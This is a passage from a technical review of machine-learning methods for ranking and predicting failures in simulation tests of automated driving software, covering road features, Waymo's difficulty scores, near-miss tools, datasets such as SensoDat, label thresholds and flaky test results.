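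*EagleSemble at the ICST 2026 Tool Competition* (Aquilino, Ritacco and Riccio, 2026) presents EagleSemble, which averages the scores of three small transformers to reduce the effect of any one model's mistakes. Each transformer has three layers and takes the length, change of direction and curvature of every segment. Two use the raw values, and the third uses values rescaled to a common range. EagleSemble calculates curvature by dividing the change of direction, in radians, by the length of the segment. In the worked example this gives 0.064, almost the same as the Menger value.

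Aquilino and colleagues also explain why the raw coordinates of the road points are a poor input. Rotating the three points in the example by 90 degrees and moving them to another part of the map gives (100, 50), (100, 60) and (94, 68). Every coordinate has changed, but the bend and the car's task are the same. A model trained on coordinates would have to learn from many examples that position and compass direction don't matter. Lengths, changes of direction and curvatures stay the same wherever the road lies.

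Aryan and colleagues describe the other three entries in the 2026 ICST contest. One of them, RoadFury, uses a transformer that takes ten values at each position along the road, and averages the model's weights over part of the training. Another, RTE4SDC, uses a transformer already trained for ranking.

KSERESNET takes as input "kinematic derivative features" of the road points, presumably rates of change such as how sharply the road turns. Its *one-dimensional residual network* slides small filters along the road, each combining a few neighbouring positions, and further layers combine the results over longer stretches.

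In *DRVN at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) describe a tool that draws each road as a 224 by 224 pixel image and gives it to VGG16, an image classifier already trained for general image recognition. They retrained its last four layers and trained some new ones on SensoDat roads, including flipped and rotated copies. The copies train the network to ignore a road's position and direction, which segment features already exclude.

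The selection tool DRVN keeps roads that score above 0.6, then picks a varied subset by comparing how the curvature changes along each road.

A picture has two weaknesses as an input. The driving area is 200 metres wide, so each pixel covers almost a metre, which is coarse when failure can depend on two metres of drift. Bartlett and colleagues also don't mention marking the start of the road. Without a marker, the road with the long straight before the bend and the road with the long straight after it look the same, apart from a flip or rotation.

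| Input | Tools | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 summary features | SDC-Scissor | Tightness and number of bends | The order of bends and straights |
| Values for each segment | ITS4SDC, ITEP4SDC, EagleSemble | The whole shape, in driving order | Position and compass direction, which don't matter on a flat plain |
| Picture | DRVN | The overall shape | Fine detail and, without a start marker, the driving direction |

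### Which features carry the signal

In the 2022 data for BeamNG.AI's moderate setting, the radius of the tightest bend was the most useful single feature, but even it left most of the uncertainty about the outcome. Birchler and colleagues measured usefulness by *information gain*, the amount by which knowing a feature reduces that uncertainty. With 45% of roads failing, the uncertainty starts at about 1 bit. Knowing the tightest radius removes 0.14 bits, and knowing the mean radius removes 0.09. The sum of the turn angles and the number of left turns remove about 0.08 each, the road's length 0.04, and the mean turn angle nothing.

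Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues studied the question in 2026 with *instance space analysis*. This method places tests on a two-dimensional map so that failing and passing tests fall in different regions as far as possible, and it shows how each feature varies across the map. They used 6,122 tests from SensoDat, half of which had failed. (They write that they included every failing test, which would make about 3,060, but SensoDat records 12,654. They don't explain the difference.)

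The researchers started with 200 features. Nineteen described the road, and 181 summarised what the car's sensors and controls had recorded during the drive. They discarded every feature whose correlation with the outcome was weaker than 0.3, which left 16. They then grouped similar features, tried combinations with one feature from each group, and kept the combination that predicted the outcomes best. It contained five road features and five vehicle features:

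| Feature | Type | Correlation with failure |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the road | Road | −0.71 |
| Area between the road's curves and straight lines joining their ends | Road | −0.46 |
| Standard deviation of the angles | Road | −0.42 |
| Smallest angle | Road | 0.36 |
| Largest angle | Road | −0.35 |
| Greatest height of the car | Vehicle | 0.47 |
| Largest steering input | Vehicle | 0.44 |
| Lowest steering value | Vehicle | −0.42 |
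| Standard deviation of the steering | Vehicle | 0.39 |
| Variation in the use of stability control | Vehicle | 0.35 |

A negative correlation means that failing roads tend to have lower values, so in this sample shorter roads failed more often. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues found that a typical failing road has a long straight followed by a sharp bend. The car speeds up on the straight and then has to steer abruptly. The height of the car matters even on flat ground because the body tilts when the car takes a bend fast.

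These results don't fit the earlier ones well. In the 2022 comparison, picking the longest roads found more failures than picking at random, and radius was the best predictor. In the 2026 sample, the shortest roads fail most often, and no radius feature is among the 16 that passed the first filter. The two collections contain different roads, and longer roads in SensoDat may have more bends that keep the car slow. A rule such as "run the longest roads first" can work on one suite and do worse than random selection on another.

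Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues then trained five types of classifier on the selected features. The best, a random forest, reached an F-score of 0.89 with the road features alone, 0.78 with the vehicle features alone and 0.94 with both. The vehicle features exist only after a test has run, so 0.89 is the relevant score for ordering tests that the car has never driven. Some vehicle features may even result from the failure, as when stability control activates while the car is sliding off the road. The researchers nevertheless present the combined model as a way to predict outcomes without running the tests.

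That is still a high score for five numbers that contain little information about the order of the bends. SDC-Scissor scored much lower with 16 features on the 2022 roads. A predictor's performance seems to depend at least as much on the collection of roads as on the type of model.

### The same road with different driving software

Except for the models with vehicle features, these predictors compute the score from the road alone. They therefore give a road the same score for every version of the driving software, even if one version fails on it and another passes.

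In Birchler and colleagues' 2022 data, BeamNG.AI on its moderate setting and Driver.AI drove the same roads. One failed on 45% of them and the other on 19%, so their outcomes must have differed on at least 26% of the roads. A classifier that uses only the road makes the same prediction for both programs, so on each of those roads it is wrong about one of them. Even the best such classifier would be wrong at least 13% of the time, averaged over both programs.

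Real classifiers did far worse. Logistic regression trained on one program's results predicted only 45% of the other's correctly, whichever program it was trained on. For Driver.AI, always predicting a pass would have been right 81% of the time.

A test order can remain useful after some changes that make a cut-off inaccurate. If a new version drives a little slower everywhere, it will fail on fewer roads, but probably on the ones that were already near the top of the list. The order becomes wrong when a change makes some roads easier and others harder. For example, a new version might brake earlier for tight bends but cut the corner on wide ones. The road points do not reflect such a change.

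Developers can work around this when they can express the difference as a number. They could add BeamNG.AI's risk setting to the features and train on drives with several values of it. A rewritten steering routine can't be expressed this way, so the model needs results from the new version. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues therefore expect predictors to need retraining when the driving software or the simulator changes. Güllü and colleagues also include changes to the car, because its tyres, suspension and weight distribution affect how fast it can take a bend.

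## How are scenarios with other road users ranked?

A model that ranks traffic scenarios needs a description of the other road users as well as the road. Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service, published the most detailed example in 2022. Its model turns a recorded drive into a list of numbers and uses them to predict whether driving software would have a collision or near miss. Waymo could use the model's scores to find situations that were hard for software the model had never been trained on. But in a later Waymo experiment, using similar scores to choose simulations worked hardly better than choosing at random.

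### Why traffic is harder to score than an empty road

The list of road points fully defines the car's task on an empty road. In traffic, the danger also depends on timing, since a crossing car may be harmless if it arrives two seconds later.

When there are several road users, one run can also contain more than one dangerous encounter. *SimADFuzz* (Yang, Zhou and Chen, 2024) gives the example of three cars at a T-junction. A red car going straight brakes for a white car turning left and comes within 5 metres of it. The red car then brakes again for a green car that has just turned right, this time 7 metres away. Two earlier tools, DriveFuzz and Doppel, include the smallest distance of the whole run in their scores. The second encounter doesn't affect that distance because the first was closer.

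Testers also cannot assume that software which handles a hard situation will handle an easier one. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that this assumption, common in testing other systems, generally fails for automated driving. For example, a car might stop for an oncoming vehicle that is very close but misjudge the gap when the vehicle is further away.

The other road users' reactions cause another problem. Developers often test new software by *log replay*, in which the software takes control of the car in a recorded drive. In the simplest version, everybody else moves exactly as recorded. If the new software brakes where the recorded car did not, the car behind may hit the tested car because it can't react. *OnCue* (2026) sorts 148 recorded encounters by the other road user's position, and in 109 of them that road user was following the car. It also separately counts the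 collisions that were the tested car's fault.

The oracle therefore needs a rule about fault. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) counts a run as a failure if the car causes a collision or leaves the drivable area. Even with a fixed rule, the result depends heavily on the *planner*, the part of the driving software that decides where the car goes. In 82 scenarios where the car ahead brakes, one planner failed in 57% and another in 28%.

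### Waymo's difficulty model

Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, trained their model on simulation results that Waymo already had. The company records its cars' drives and cuts the recordings into short segments. Engineers replay the segments in simulation with *development planners*, new versions of the planner that they are still working on. A segment gets the label 1 if the simulation led to a collision or near miss attributable to the planner, and 0 otherwise.

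The model computes a score in three steps:

1. A program draws two images of the segment as seen from above. One shows the path of the recording car. The other shows the lanes, crosswalks and stop signs, along with the paths of the other road users.
2. A neural network for images turns each picture into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that summarises it.
3. A small second network turns the embedding into a score between 0 and 1.

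The researchers trained the image network on a separate task, deciding whether two images came from the same segment. To do this well, the network has to learn which paths fit which traffic situations. The task needs no collision labels, so the network can train on far more recordings than the engineers have simulated.

The images show the recorded drive, so Waymo can score a segment before simulating it. However, they also show how the recording car responded. For example, any swerve would appear in the first image.

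Bronstein and colleagues trained the second network on 5,600 positive examples and 80,000 negative ones, so 6.5% of the examples were positive. Collisions and near misses are so rare in simulation that the researchers had first cut the number of negatives by several orders of magnitude. If they kept one negative in a hundred, for example, the true rate would be about 0.07%. The network's scores are therefore far too high as probabilities, though they can still put the segments in the right order. The researchers deliberately left the scores uncalibrated because adjusting them to such a low rate is numerically unstable.

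Like the predictors that use only road points, the network receives no information about the driving software, in this case by design. The training results came from several development planners in different regions, so that the quirks of any one planner would average out and leave the difficulty of the situation.

### Collisions rose with the score for a new planner

Bronstein and colleagues then scored more than five million ten-second segments from about 14,000 hours of driving. Waymo had recorded this driving more than six months after the drives used to train the difficulty model. Half of the segments scored below about 0.09, and about 0.5%, or some 25,000 segments, scored above 0.85.

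The researchers tested the scores on a planner that was built differently from the development planners and had learned to drive by imitating recorded drives. They simulated it 16 times on each of 20,000 randomly chosen segments and divided the segments into ten groups by score. The collision rate rose clearly from the lowest-scoring group to the highest. The planner also left the road or its route more often in higher-scoring groups, though this trend was weaker.

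Another experiment supports this. In some training runs, the planner's own recent errors determined which groups its next examples came from. With one setting, at least 75% of those examples soon came from the highest-scoring tenth.

However, Bronstein and colleagues used the scores to choose training data, not to order tests. A planner trained on a tenth of the data, with increasing weight on difficult segments, collided in 1.25% of the test segments, compared with 1.46% for a planner trained on all the data. This is indirect evidence that the scores would help order tests. The new planner did fail more often on segments with high scores, but the experiment doesn't measure how many failures a developer would find in, say, the first thousand simulations.

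Some of the effect may also come from separating empty streets from busy ones. When the researchers inspected a random sample, the Waymo car was the only moving road user in about half of the segments. In another quarter, other road users were moving but not necessarily close enough to matter. If all the failures were in the remaining quarter, a simple rule that ran that quarter first, in random order, would find the average failure an eighth of the way through the suite, for an APFD of about 0.875. Bronstein and colleagues acknowledge that a rule for removing nearly empty scenes might replace their model. A learned score for traffic should therefore have to beat such a rule as well as random order.

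They also checked whether log replay had distorted the results. They ran a second test in which other vehicles reacted to the planner, using segments with at least eight vehicles that could do so. The collision rate of one version of the planner barely changed, from 1.50% to 1.47%. But these segments were much harder than the original ones, and about a quarter of them were in the highest-scoring tenth. The nearly unchanged rate on harder segments suggests that replay causes some collisions that reacting drivers would avoid, but that many collisions are not caused by replay.

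### Results from the current planner were worth more than old scores

Two years later, in *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (2024), Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues at Waymo tested difficulty scores as a way to choose simulations. They used 44,911 recorded segments, each with 32 simulated runs of one planner. They looked at the *time to collision*, the time until two road users would hit each other if they carried on as they were. A segment counted as a failure if this time fell to 0.43 seconds or less in about a quarter of its runs. They chose that threshold so that 1% of the segments, or about 449, would fail.

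Each method could then pick 2,246 segments, 5% of the total:

| How the method picked segments | Segments already simulated with this planner | Share of failures found | Failures found, out of 449 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | None used | 4.8% | 22 |
| By difficulty scores from earlier planners | None used | 5.1% | 23 |
| By a model trained on randomly chosen segments | 50 | 36.8% | 165 |
| By a model that chose its own training segments | 50 | 38.8% | 174 |
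| The same, with some cheaper simulations | Same cost as 50 | 51.1% | 229 |

The models in the last three rows are *Gaussian processes*, which predict a segment's result from the results of similar segments and estimate how uncertain each prediction is. Segments count as similar here if their embeddings, shortened to 12 numbers, are close together. After 20 random segments, the model in the fourth row chose two batches of 15 that should most reduce its uncertainty about which segments fail. The method in the last row, called BAMS, could also get a rough result for a segment from five runs instead of 32.

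Most of the improvement comes from training the model on some results for the current planner. Training on fifty randomly chosen segments raised the share of failures found from about 5% to 37%. Letting the model choose its own segments added two percentage points, and the simulations that need less compute added twelve. When the researchers used the difficulty scores to choose the training segments, the model found 31.5% of the failures, fewer than with randomly chosen segments.

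These figures understate how many failures a developer could find with a sorted list. The methods drew segments at random, favouring those with higher scores, so that the results would also give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. A developer who instead sorted all the segments by BAMS's predictions and ran the top 2,246 would find 80% of the failures.

One possible reason the difficulty scores did so badly after the encouraging result of 2022 is that the two studies define failure differently. The 2022 model learned to predict collisions and near misses that were the planner's fault, while Sinha and colleagues counted very short times to collision. The simulations also differed, because in the 2024 data the other road users' movements were simulated too. The poor result therefore doesn't prove that difficulty fails to carry over between planners, but it suggests that a developer who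 ranks tests by old results should check that the old labels and the new oracle define failure the same way.

BAMS needs a graded result, such as a time to collision, and doesn't work well with a plain pass or fail.

Operators have other ways to save simulation time. Waymo (2022) reports that its collision-avoidance testing simulates every scenario used in the safety evaluation of a new release, and can run thousands within hours. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes smaller "student" versions of its simulation models, which make very large numbers of runs practical. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tests a commercial truck planner by searching within a single scenario for the random disturbances that make the truck hit a nearby vehicle, rather than by ranking a list of scenarios.

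### Finding near misses in tests that passed

A car can pass a test despite nearly crashing. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Stocco and colleagues, 2025) presents Foresee, a tool that ranks these near misses and tests variations of them. Foresee needs one complete run of each test before it can rank anything.

Foresee takes the record of that run as input, including the vehicles' positions, speeds and turning rates. It first lists vehicles that came within 10 metres of the tested car and pedestrians who came within 50 metres. It then checks which of them crossed the car's path, and how closely. For the others, it makes small changes to the tested car's speed and turning rate and calculates where the car would have gone. If one of these altered paths passes within 2 metres of the other road user, Foresee marks the encounter as critical. It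 ranks the moments by type of encounter and type of road user, and breaks ties by distance. Every step uses fixed rules about motion, so unlike the other methods here, Foresee needs no training.

The tool then extracts a few seconds of the simulation around each top-ranked moment. It makes four variants of each clip, either by replacing a nearby vehicle with another model or by giving the nearest vehicle a random steering angle. Running the clips shows whether the tested car can still avoid a collision.

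Naziri, Stocco and colleagues tried this on 120 routes in CARLA, a city-driving simulator, with two driving systems called InterFuser and Transfuser. They left out routes on which a system already failed, which left 103 for InterFuser and 111 for Transfuser. With clips of ten seconds and up to four moments per route, the average numbers of collisions over three repetitions were:

| How the moments were chosen | InterFuser | Transfuser |
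|---|---|---|
| At random | 33 | 21 |
| SelfOracle | 65 | 23 |
| Foresee | 94 | 28 |
| Every second of every run | 233 | Not tested |

SelfOracle, the learned baseline, is a network trained to reproduce images from the car's front camera. Poor reproduction suggests that the images are unusual, so SelfOracle flags the moment as risky. Across both driving systems, Foresee found 38% more collisions than SelfOracle and 129% more than random choice.

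Testing every second took 66.5 hours, compared with 6.4 hours for Foresee. Foresee found more collisions per hour (14.6 against 3.5) but missed about 60% of the collisions that the full search found.

The paper doesn't discuss whether higher-ranked moments led to more collisions, but its results can be used to check. For InterFuser, the top-ranked moments produced 24 collisions from 88 moments (27%), the second-ranked produced 33 from 86 (38%), and the third- and fourth-ranked together produced 37 from 100 (37%). The moments ranked riskiest therefore had the lowest collision rate. For Transfuser, the rates were roughly the same at every rank. Foresee is good at picking a short list of risky moments, but the order within the list seems to add little.

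The choice of moments matters. When the researchers replaced the full method with a list of nearby road users in order of appearance, InterFuser had only 30 collisions from 335 moments. Transfuser had 34 collisions from 384 moments, which was slightly more collisions than with Foresee but from twice as many moments.

Two details make the totals less impressive. Each moment has four variants, so InterFuser's 94 collisions came from roughly 1,100 short simulations, a rate of about 8%. The count also doesn't separate collisions by fault. About 70 of the 94 were side collisions with other vehicles, and some variants steer a neighbouring vehicle at random, so the tested car may have been unable to avoid some of these collisions.

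Foresee also found failures that DriveFuzz, a method that changes whole scenarios, had missed. For InterFuser, DriveFuzz found 33 new failures in two rounds, and Foresee found another 31 on the routes that still passed. For Transfuser, DriveFuzz found 37 and Foresee found another 17.

Naziri, Stocco and colleagues also trained a random forest to predict which close encounters would become collisions in the full search, using the shortest time to collision, the distance and the relative speed as inputs. It identified between 64% and 86% of the encounters that led to a collision in four of the five scenario types, but only 31% in the fifth. Between 12% and 41% of the encounters it flagged led to a collision. Some failures developed from encounters at distances of more than 80 metres, so distance alone is a poor predictor.

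### A cheap copy of the planner

Another way to predict a collision is to train a small network to imitate the planner and see where the copy would drive. The copy, called a *surrogate model*, takes less computation to run than the planner. Unlike Waymo's difficulty scores, its predictions are specific to one planner, so a changed planner needs a new copy.

*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) tests such copies of two planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, on 5,119 recorded situations. SparseDrive collided within three seconds in 1.60% of them, or about 82. Its copy predicted a collision in about 78, and 60% of those predictions were right. For DiffusionDrive's copy, 67% of the collision predictions were right.

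The published rates also give a recall of about 57% for SparseDrive and 54% for DiffusionDrive. A developer who ran the 78 flagged SparseDrive situations first would find about 47 of the 82 collisions, while 78 random situations would include one or two. Treated as a yes-or-no ranking, the flags have an AUC of only about 0.78 because the other 35 collisions are scattered among 5,000 unflagged situations, but the ranking works very well for the situations run first.

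Missed collisions are acceptable for the paper's purpose, which is to generate difficult scenes for training, because a miss only reduces variety. Misses would matter more to a developer who stops testing early. The comparison also uses the recorded movements of other road users, so it doesn't show how well a copy would predict collisions in traffic that reacts to the vehicle.

### Graph networks, transformers and language models

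A graph neural network suits traffic because it can handle a varying number of road users. Its input is a set of nodes, which can stand for road users and points on the road, with links between related nodes. An extra pedestrian can be added as another node. The network updates each node's numbers using those of its neighbours, then combines the numbers from all the nodes into a score.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dance of the ADS*, use such a network in a tool called ScenarioFuzz. The tool creates many variations of a scenario, keeps those that the network expects to cause an error, sorts them by score and simulates the top few. As results come in, it retrains the network. Compared with other methods, ScenarioFuzz took 60.3% less time on average and found 103% more failing scenarios per unit of time. These figures are for the whole tool, which also has its own way of creating scenarios,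 so they don't reveal how well the network's scores predict failure. (Other tools, such as SPECTRE and STRaP, order traffic scenarios by search or coverage.)

Yang and colleagues' tool, SimADFuzz, scores scenarios with a transformer that processes the tested car's position, speed, acceleration and heading throughout a run. This preserves the order of events, which a single minimum distance doesn't record. SimADFuzz uses the score to choose which finished scenarios to vary next. It can't use the score to decide whether to run a scenario, because the data exist only after the simulation. SimADFuzz found ten more distinct violations than a version that chose and varied scenarios at random, but this comparison again measures the combined effect of two changes, one to selection and one to variation.

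Large language models can also assess a traffic scenario from a written description. Gao, Piccinini and Betz (2025), in *Risk-Aware Driving Scenario Analysis with Large Language Models*, gave three models 100 simulated scenarios that had ended in a collision and asked which road user the car had hit. The answer depended mostly on how the prompt described the scene:

| Description in the prompt | Correct answers |
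|---|---|
| Positions on a map | Under 25% |
| Positions relative to the tested car | About 75% |
| Distances and times to collision, already calculated | Over 90% |

The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now old, and newer ones may handle raw positions better. A bigger limitation is that the prompt included the path the tested car had driven in the simulation, so the models were explaining a known result rather than forecasting one. All 100 scenarios were also collisions, so the experiment can't show how often a model would wrongly flag a harmless scenario. In the best case, the prompt already included the times to collision, and a short program that picked the smallest one might have done as well.

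*World models*, which generate video of what a car's camera will show next, could in principle forecast a crash without a conventional simulator. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tests three of them on 100 recorded accidents. Half a second before impact, and with the car's actual path as input, two existing models generated a collision in only 9% and 12% of cases, while the paper's own model did so in 86%. All the clips ended in collisions, so the figures don't measure false alarms. A crash-free video from either existing model is very weak evidence that a scenario can safely be tested last.

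## What data do the models learn from, and how good are the labels?

Failure predictors learn from archives of simulated tests and from recorded drives that developers replay in simulation. Crash reports are a third possible source. Each training example needs a *label*, usually pass or fail. When a car drives alone on a road, repeating the test nearly always gives the same label, though the label depends on a threshold that the researchers chose. In traffic, the same test can easily pass in one run and fail in the next.

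### SensoDat: 32,580 finished drives

Birchler and colleagues published the SensoDat dataset in January 2024 so that researchers could develop testing methods without running new simulations. It contains 19,926 drives that passed and 12,654 that failed in the BeamNG.tech simulator.

Three programs generated the roads. The genetic algorithm Frenetic generated 12,135 of them. FreneticV (7,949 roads) is a version of Frenetic that produces fewer invalid roads, such as roads that cross themselves. AmbieGen (12,496 roads) searches for roads that differ from each other and are likely to make the car fail.

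For every drive, SensoDat stores the test verdict, the simulation settings, the car's position over time and the readings of 81 simulated sensors, including steering, wheel speed and brake temperature. The readings include no camera images. The car also drives alone, so a model can't learn anything about traffic from this data.

SensoDat doesn't resemble ordinary driving, because the generators search for failures. Its 39% failure share doesn't measure how often the car would leave its lane on a normal trip. Many of the passing roads are probably near misses too, since the generators were pushing the car towards the edge of its lane. SensoDat therefore contains few easy roads, and a model trained on it would have to extrapolate to score an ordinary country road.

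### What the out-of-bounds threshold means

The verdicts in SensoDat depend on an *out-of-bounds threshold*, which Birchler and colleagues set at 0.5 for balance. *Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study* (2022) explains that, in the contest software on which these experiments build, a test fails if the share of the car's area outside the lane exceeds the threshold. At 0.5, that means more than half of the car is outside the lane.

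Suppose the lane is 4 metres wide and the car is 2 metres wide and parallel to the lane. The car starts to cross the line when it is 1 metre from the centre of the lane, and it is completely outside at 3 metres. Five drives with maximum drifts of 0.9, 1.4, 1.7, 2.2 and 2.6 metres would get these verdicts:

| Threshold | Drift at which a test fails | Failures among the five drives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.3 m | 4 |
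| 0.30 | 1.6 m | 3 |
| 0.50 | 2.0 m | 2 |
| 0.85 | 2.7 m | 0 |

Researchers do use different values. *Diversity-guided Search Exploration for Self-driving Cars Test Generation through Frenet Space Encoding* (2024) requires at least 85% of the car to stay in the lane, which is a threshold of 0.15, but also gives a setting of 30% for its experiments. (With a 4-metre lane, the 0.5 of SensoDat matches the two-metre rule that Birchler and colleagues used in 2021.)

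Moving the threshold changes how many drives fail but not which are worst. Using a different kind of rule can change both. In *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026), a car fails at lane keeping if it stays more than half a metre from the centre of its route for two seconds outside intersections. Under this rule, a car would fail for driving steadily 60 centimetres off centre without touching the line, but would pass if it swerved right out of its lane and back within two seconds.

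SensoDat keeps the car's whole path, so a researcher can apply a stricter threshold without rerunning the simulations. A looser threshold works only if the recording continues after the car has left its lane.

### Recorded drives and crash reports

Fleet logs record real roads with real people on them, which SensoDat lacks, but they contain few failures. Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025) note in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* that high-risk situations are very rare in recorded driving data. A log also doesn't show how new driving software would have performed, so the labels have to come from log replay, as they did for Waymo's difficulty model.

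Crash reports have the opposite problem, because they contain only failures. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) uses reports of automated vehicle crashes collected by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Each report has a written account of the events and fixed fields, such as the type of road, whether there was a work zone, and what each vehicle was doing before the crash.

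Parashar and Fan could not use most of the reports. Of 2,295 crashes, 384 had redacted accounts. They then kept only crashes in which both vehicles were going straight or turning, because their simulator could easily reproduce these movements. That left 235 crashes, of which 214 happened at intersections and only one in a traffic circle.

Parashar and Fan used a language model to create new tests from the reports in three steps. The model rewrote the account, chose details such as speeds and gaps, and then adjusted them using the simulation results. In the first step, it also replaced crashes that were no use for testing the software, such as those in which a careless driver hit the automated car from behind. The tests therefore resemble a type of crash rather than reconstruct a particular one.

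Training a failure predictor on such reports would be harder because a classifier also needs passing examples, and a crash database has none. A developer could add ordinary recorded drives as passing examples, but the model might then learn to tell the two sources apart instead of what makes a situation dangerous. The 235 crashes are also very few compared with the thousands of failures in SensoDat.

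### Throwing away passing tests changes the scores

When failures are rare, developers often discard most of the passing examples before training. If one drive in a thousand fails, a model that always predicts a pass is right 99.9% of the time, and nearly all the training computation goes into similar examples. Discarding passes reduces the computing needed for training and gives the failures more weight. Duplicating the failures, as Birchler and colleagues did for SDC-Scissor, also increases their share of the data, without losing any passing examples.

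Either method inflates the scores. Suppose a developer has 100,100 drives, of which 100 failed. The developer keeps all the failures and a random one in a hundred of the passes. A model that learned the remaining data perfectly would give these scores:

| Type of road | Failures | Passes | True failure rate | Passes kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp bend after a long straight | 50 | 5,000 | 0.99% | 50 | 0.50 |
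| Other sharp bends | 40 | 20,000 | 0.20% | 200 | 0.17 |
| Gentle bends only | 10 | 75,000 | 0.01% | 750 | 0.01 |

The scores give the right order but can't be used as probabilities. Based on the scores, a developer who ran 100 new roads of the first type would expect 50 failures, but would probably see one. The scores of all 100,100 drives add up to about 6,850 predicted failures instead of 100.

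If the developer knows what fraction r of the passes was kept, a score s can be converted back into a probability q:

q = r × s / (r × s + 1 − s)

With r = 0.01, a score of 0.50 becomes 0.0099, as in the table. Duplicating every failure k times is equivalent to setting r = 1/k. If resampling leaves equal numbers of passes and failures in the training data, a score of 0.5 corresponds to the original failure share. For Driver.AI, which failed on 19% of its roads, a score of 0.5 from a well-fitted model would then mean a 19% risk of failure.

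The conversion never changes the order of two tests, because q always rises with s, but it matters when the developer combines the score with another quantity, such as running time. Suppose roads of the first type take four minutes to simulate and those of the second take one. To find the most failures per minute, the developer would divide each test's chance of failing by its running time. The raw scores give 0.125 per minute for the first type and 0.17 for the second, so the second would run first. The true rates give 0.25% and 0.20%, so the first type should run first.

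The formula also assumes that the developer discarded passes at random. If the developer mostly discarded boring ones, the scores of boring and interesting roads are inflated by different amounts, and even the roads' ranking can change.

### The same test can pass once and fail once

Software testers call a test *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nothing has changed. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured this for five combinations of simulator, driving software and type of test. They ran 1,000 random tests ten times each (only 100 tests for Transfuser, which is slow), with the simulators' random settings fixed as far as possible. The table gives the share of tests whose verdict changed at least once in the ten runs:

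| Simulator and driving software | Minutes per run | Staying in lane | Distance to other cars | Distance to fixed objects | Reaching the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamNG, built-in driver, empty road | 1 | 1% | – | – | – |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, town with traffic | 2 | 67% | 74% | 33% | 23% |
| CARLA, built-in driver | 1.5 | 6% | 7% | 16% | 4% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 5.6 | 1% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
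| CARLA, Transfuser | 12 | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

The first row covers the same kind of task as SensoDat, and its labels are very stable. Even if the nine flaky tests had failed in half of their runs, a single run would give the less common verdict for only about 0.5% of all tests. Flaky labels therefore can't explain the low accuracy of some road-based predictors. In the second row, the same simulator and driver produce mostly unstable verdicts in a town with other traffic.

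The driving software also affects how often verdicts are flaky. Pylot and Transfuser drove in the same simulator on comparable tests, but the lane-keeping verdict was flaky for 1% of Pylot's tests and 40% of Transfuser's. Amini and colleagues suggest that small differences in the camera images affect Transfuser more because a single neural network does all the driving. Pylot has a separate conventional controller that can smooth out such errors.

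The flaky-test rates for CARLA's built-in driver may be too low. In another experiment with about 1,000 tests per method, the driver broke the lane rule in 203 tests when each ran once, and in 611 when each ran ten times and any violation counted. That gap would require about 400 flaky tests, but the table implies only 60. Amini and colleagues don't explain the difference.

In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each with a newer version of Transfuser. The number of violations varied between runs in 40 of them (31%). This definition of flaky is broader because it includes scenarios that fail every time but have, for example, one collision in some runs and two in others.

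In one scenario, the tested car met a red car at a four-way junction. It got through safely in one run, hit the red car in another, and got stuck in a third. In a fourth, it got stuck, then tried to drive on and hit both the red car and a motorcyclist. Osikowicz and colleagues suspect that tiny differences in the vehicles' positions grew into these different outcomes. Such differences can come from rounding in the calculations or from parts of the program finishing in a different order.

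In a simpler simulator, MetaDrive, repeated runs of each of the 200 scenarios tested gave identical results. This isn't a direct comparison, because the MetaDrive tests used different driving software and had no pedestrians or cyclists, but it shows that a traffic simulator can be repeatable.

Unrecorded differences in traffic are another source of variation. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) points out that CARLA doesn't record how many of the requested vehicles and pedestrians it actually places in the scene. Two runs with identical settings can therefore have different traffic, and a model trained on the settings can't account for the difference. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) includes a mobile robot among the systems whose results vary between runs, so the problem isn't limited to cars.

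Flaky labels do the most harm when real failures are rare. Suppose that ten of 10,000 tests fail every time, and that each of the others has a 0.5% chance of failing in any run. A single run would then produce about 60 failures, of which 50 would probably not recur. A model that ranked the ten consistent failures first but couldn't predict the others would have an AUC of only about 0.58. In SensoDat, where thousands of drives fail, the same amount of noise would hardly be noticeable.

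### What reruns cost and what they fix

Running every test ten times gives better labels but takes ten times as much machine time. Ten machines could finish 4,800 one-minute tests in a night, but only 480 if each test ran ten times. Repeating all the drives in SensoDat once would take one machine about three weeks, and repeating them ten times would take more than seven months.

Reruns mainly help with tests that fail occasionally. If a test fails in 10% of its runs, ten runs have a 65% chance of including at least one failure. The developer still has to decide how to label a test with mixed results. A majority vote would label this test a pass, although a car that crashes once in ten attempts is dangerous. Training on the share of failed runs avoids this choice and keeps more information than a pass/fail label.

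Some earlier studies discarded flaky tests, whose results vary between runs. Amini and colleagues argue against this after watching videos of 40 such tests. Only one contained something physically impossible, a street that disappeared from under the car. In 11, the car or the vehicles around it became unstable, for example by spinning on the spot. The other 28 showed ordinary variation, such as hitting another car in one run and just missing it in the next, and testers would want to find these borderline situations.

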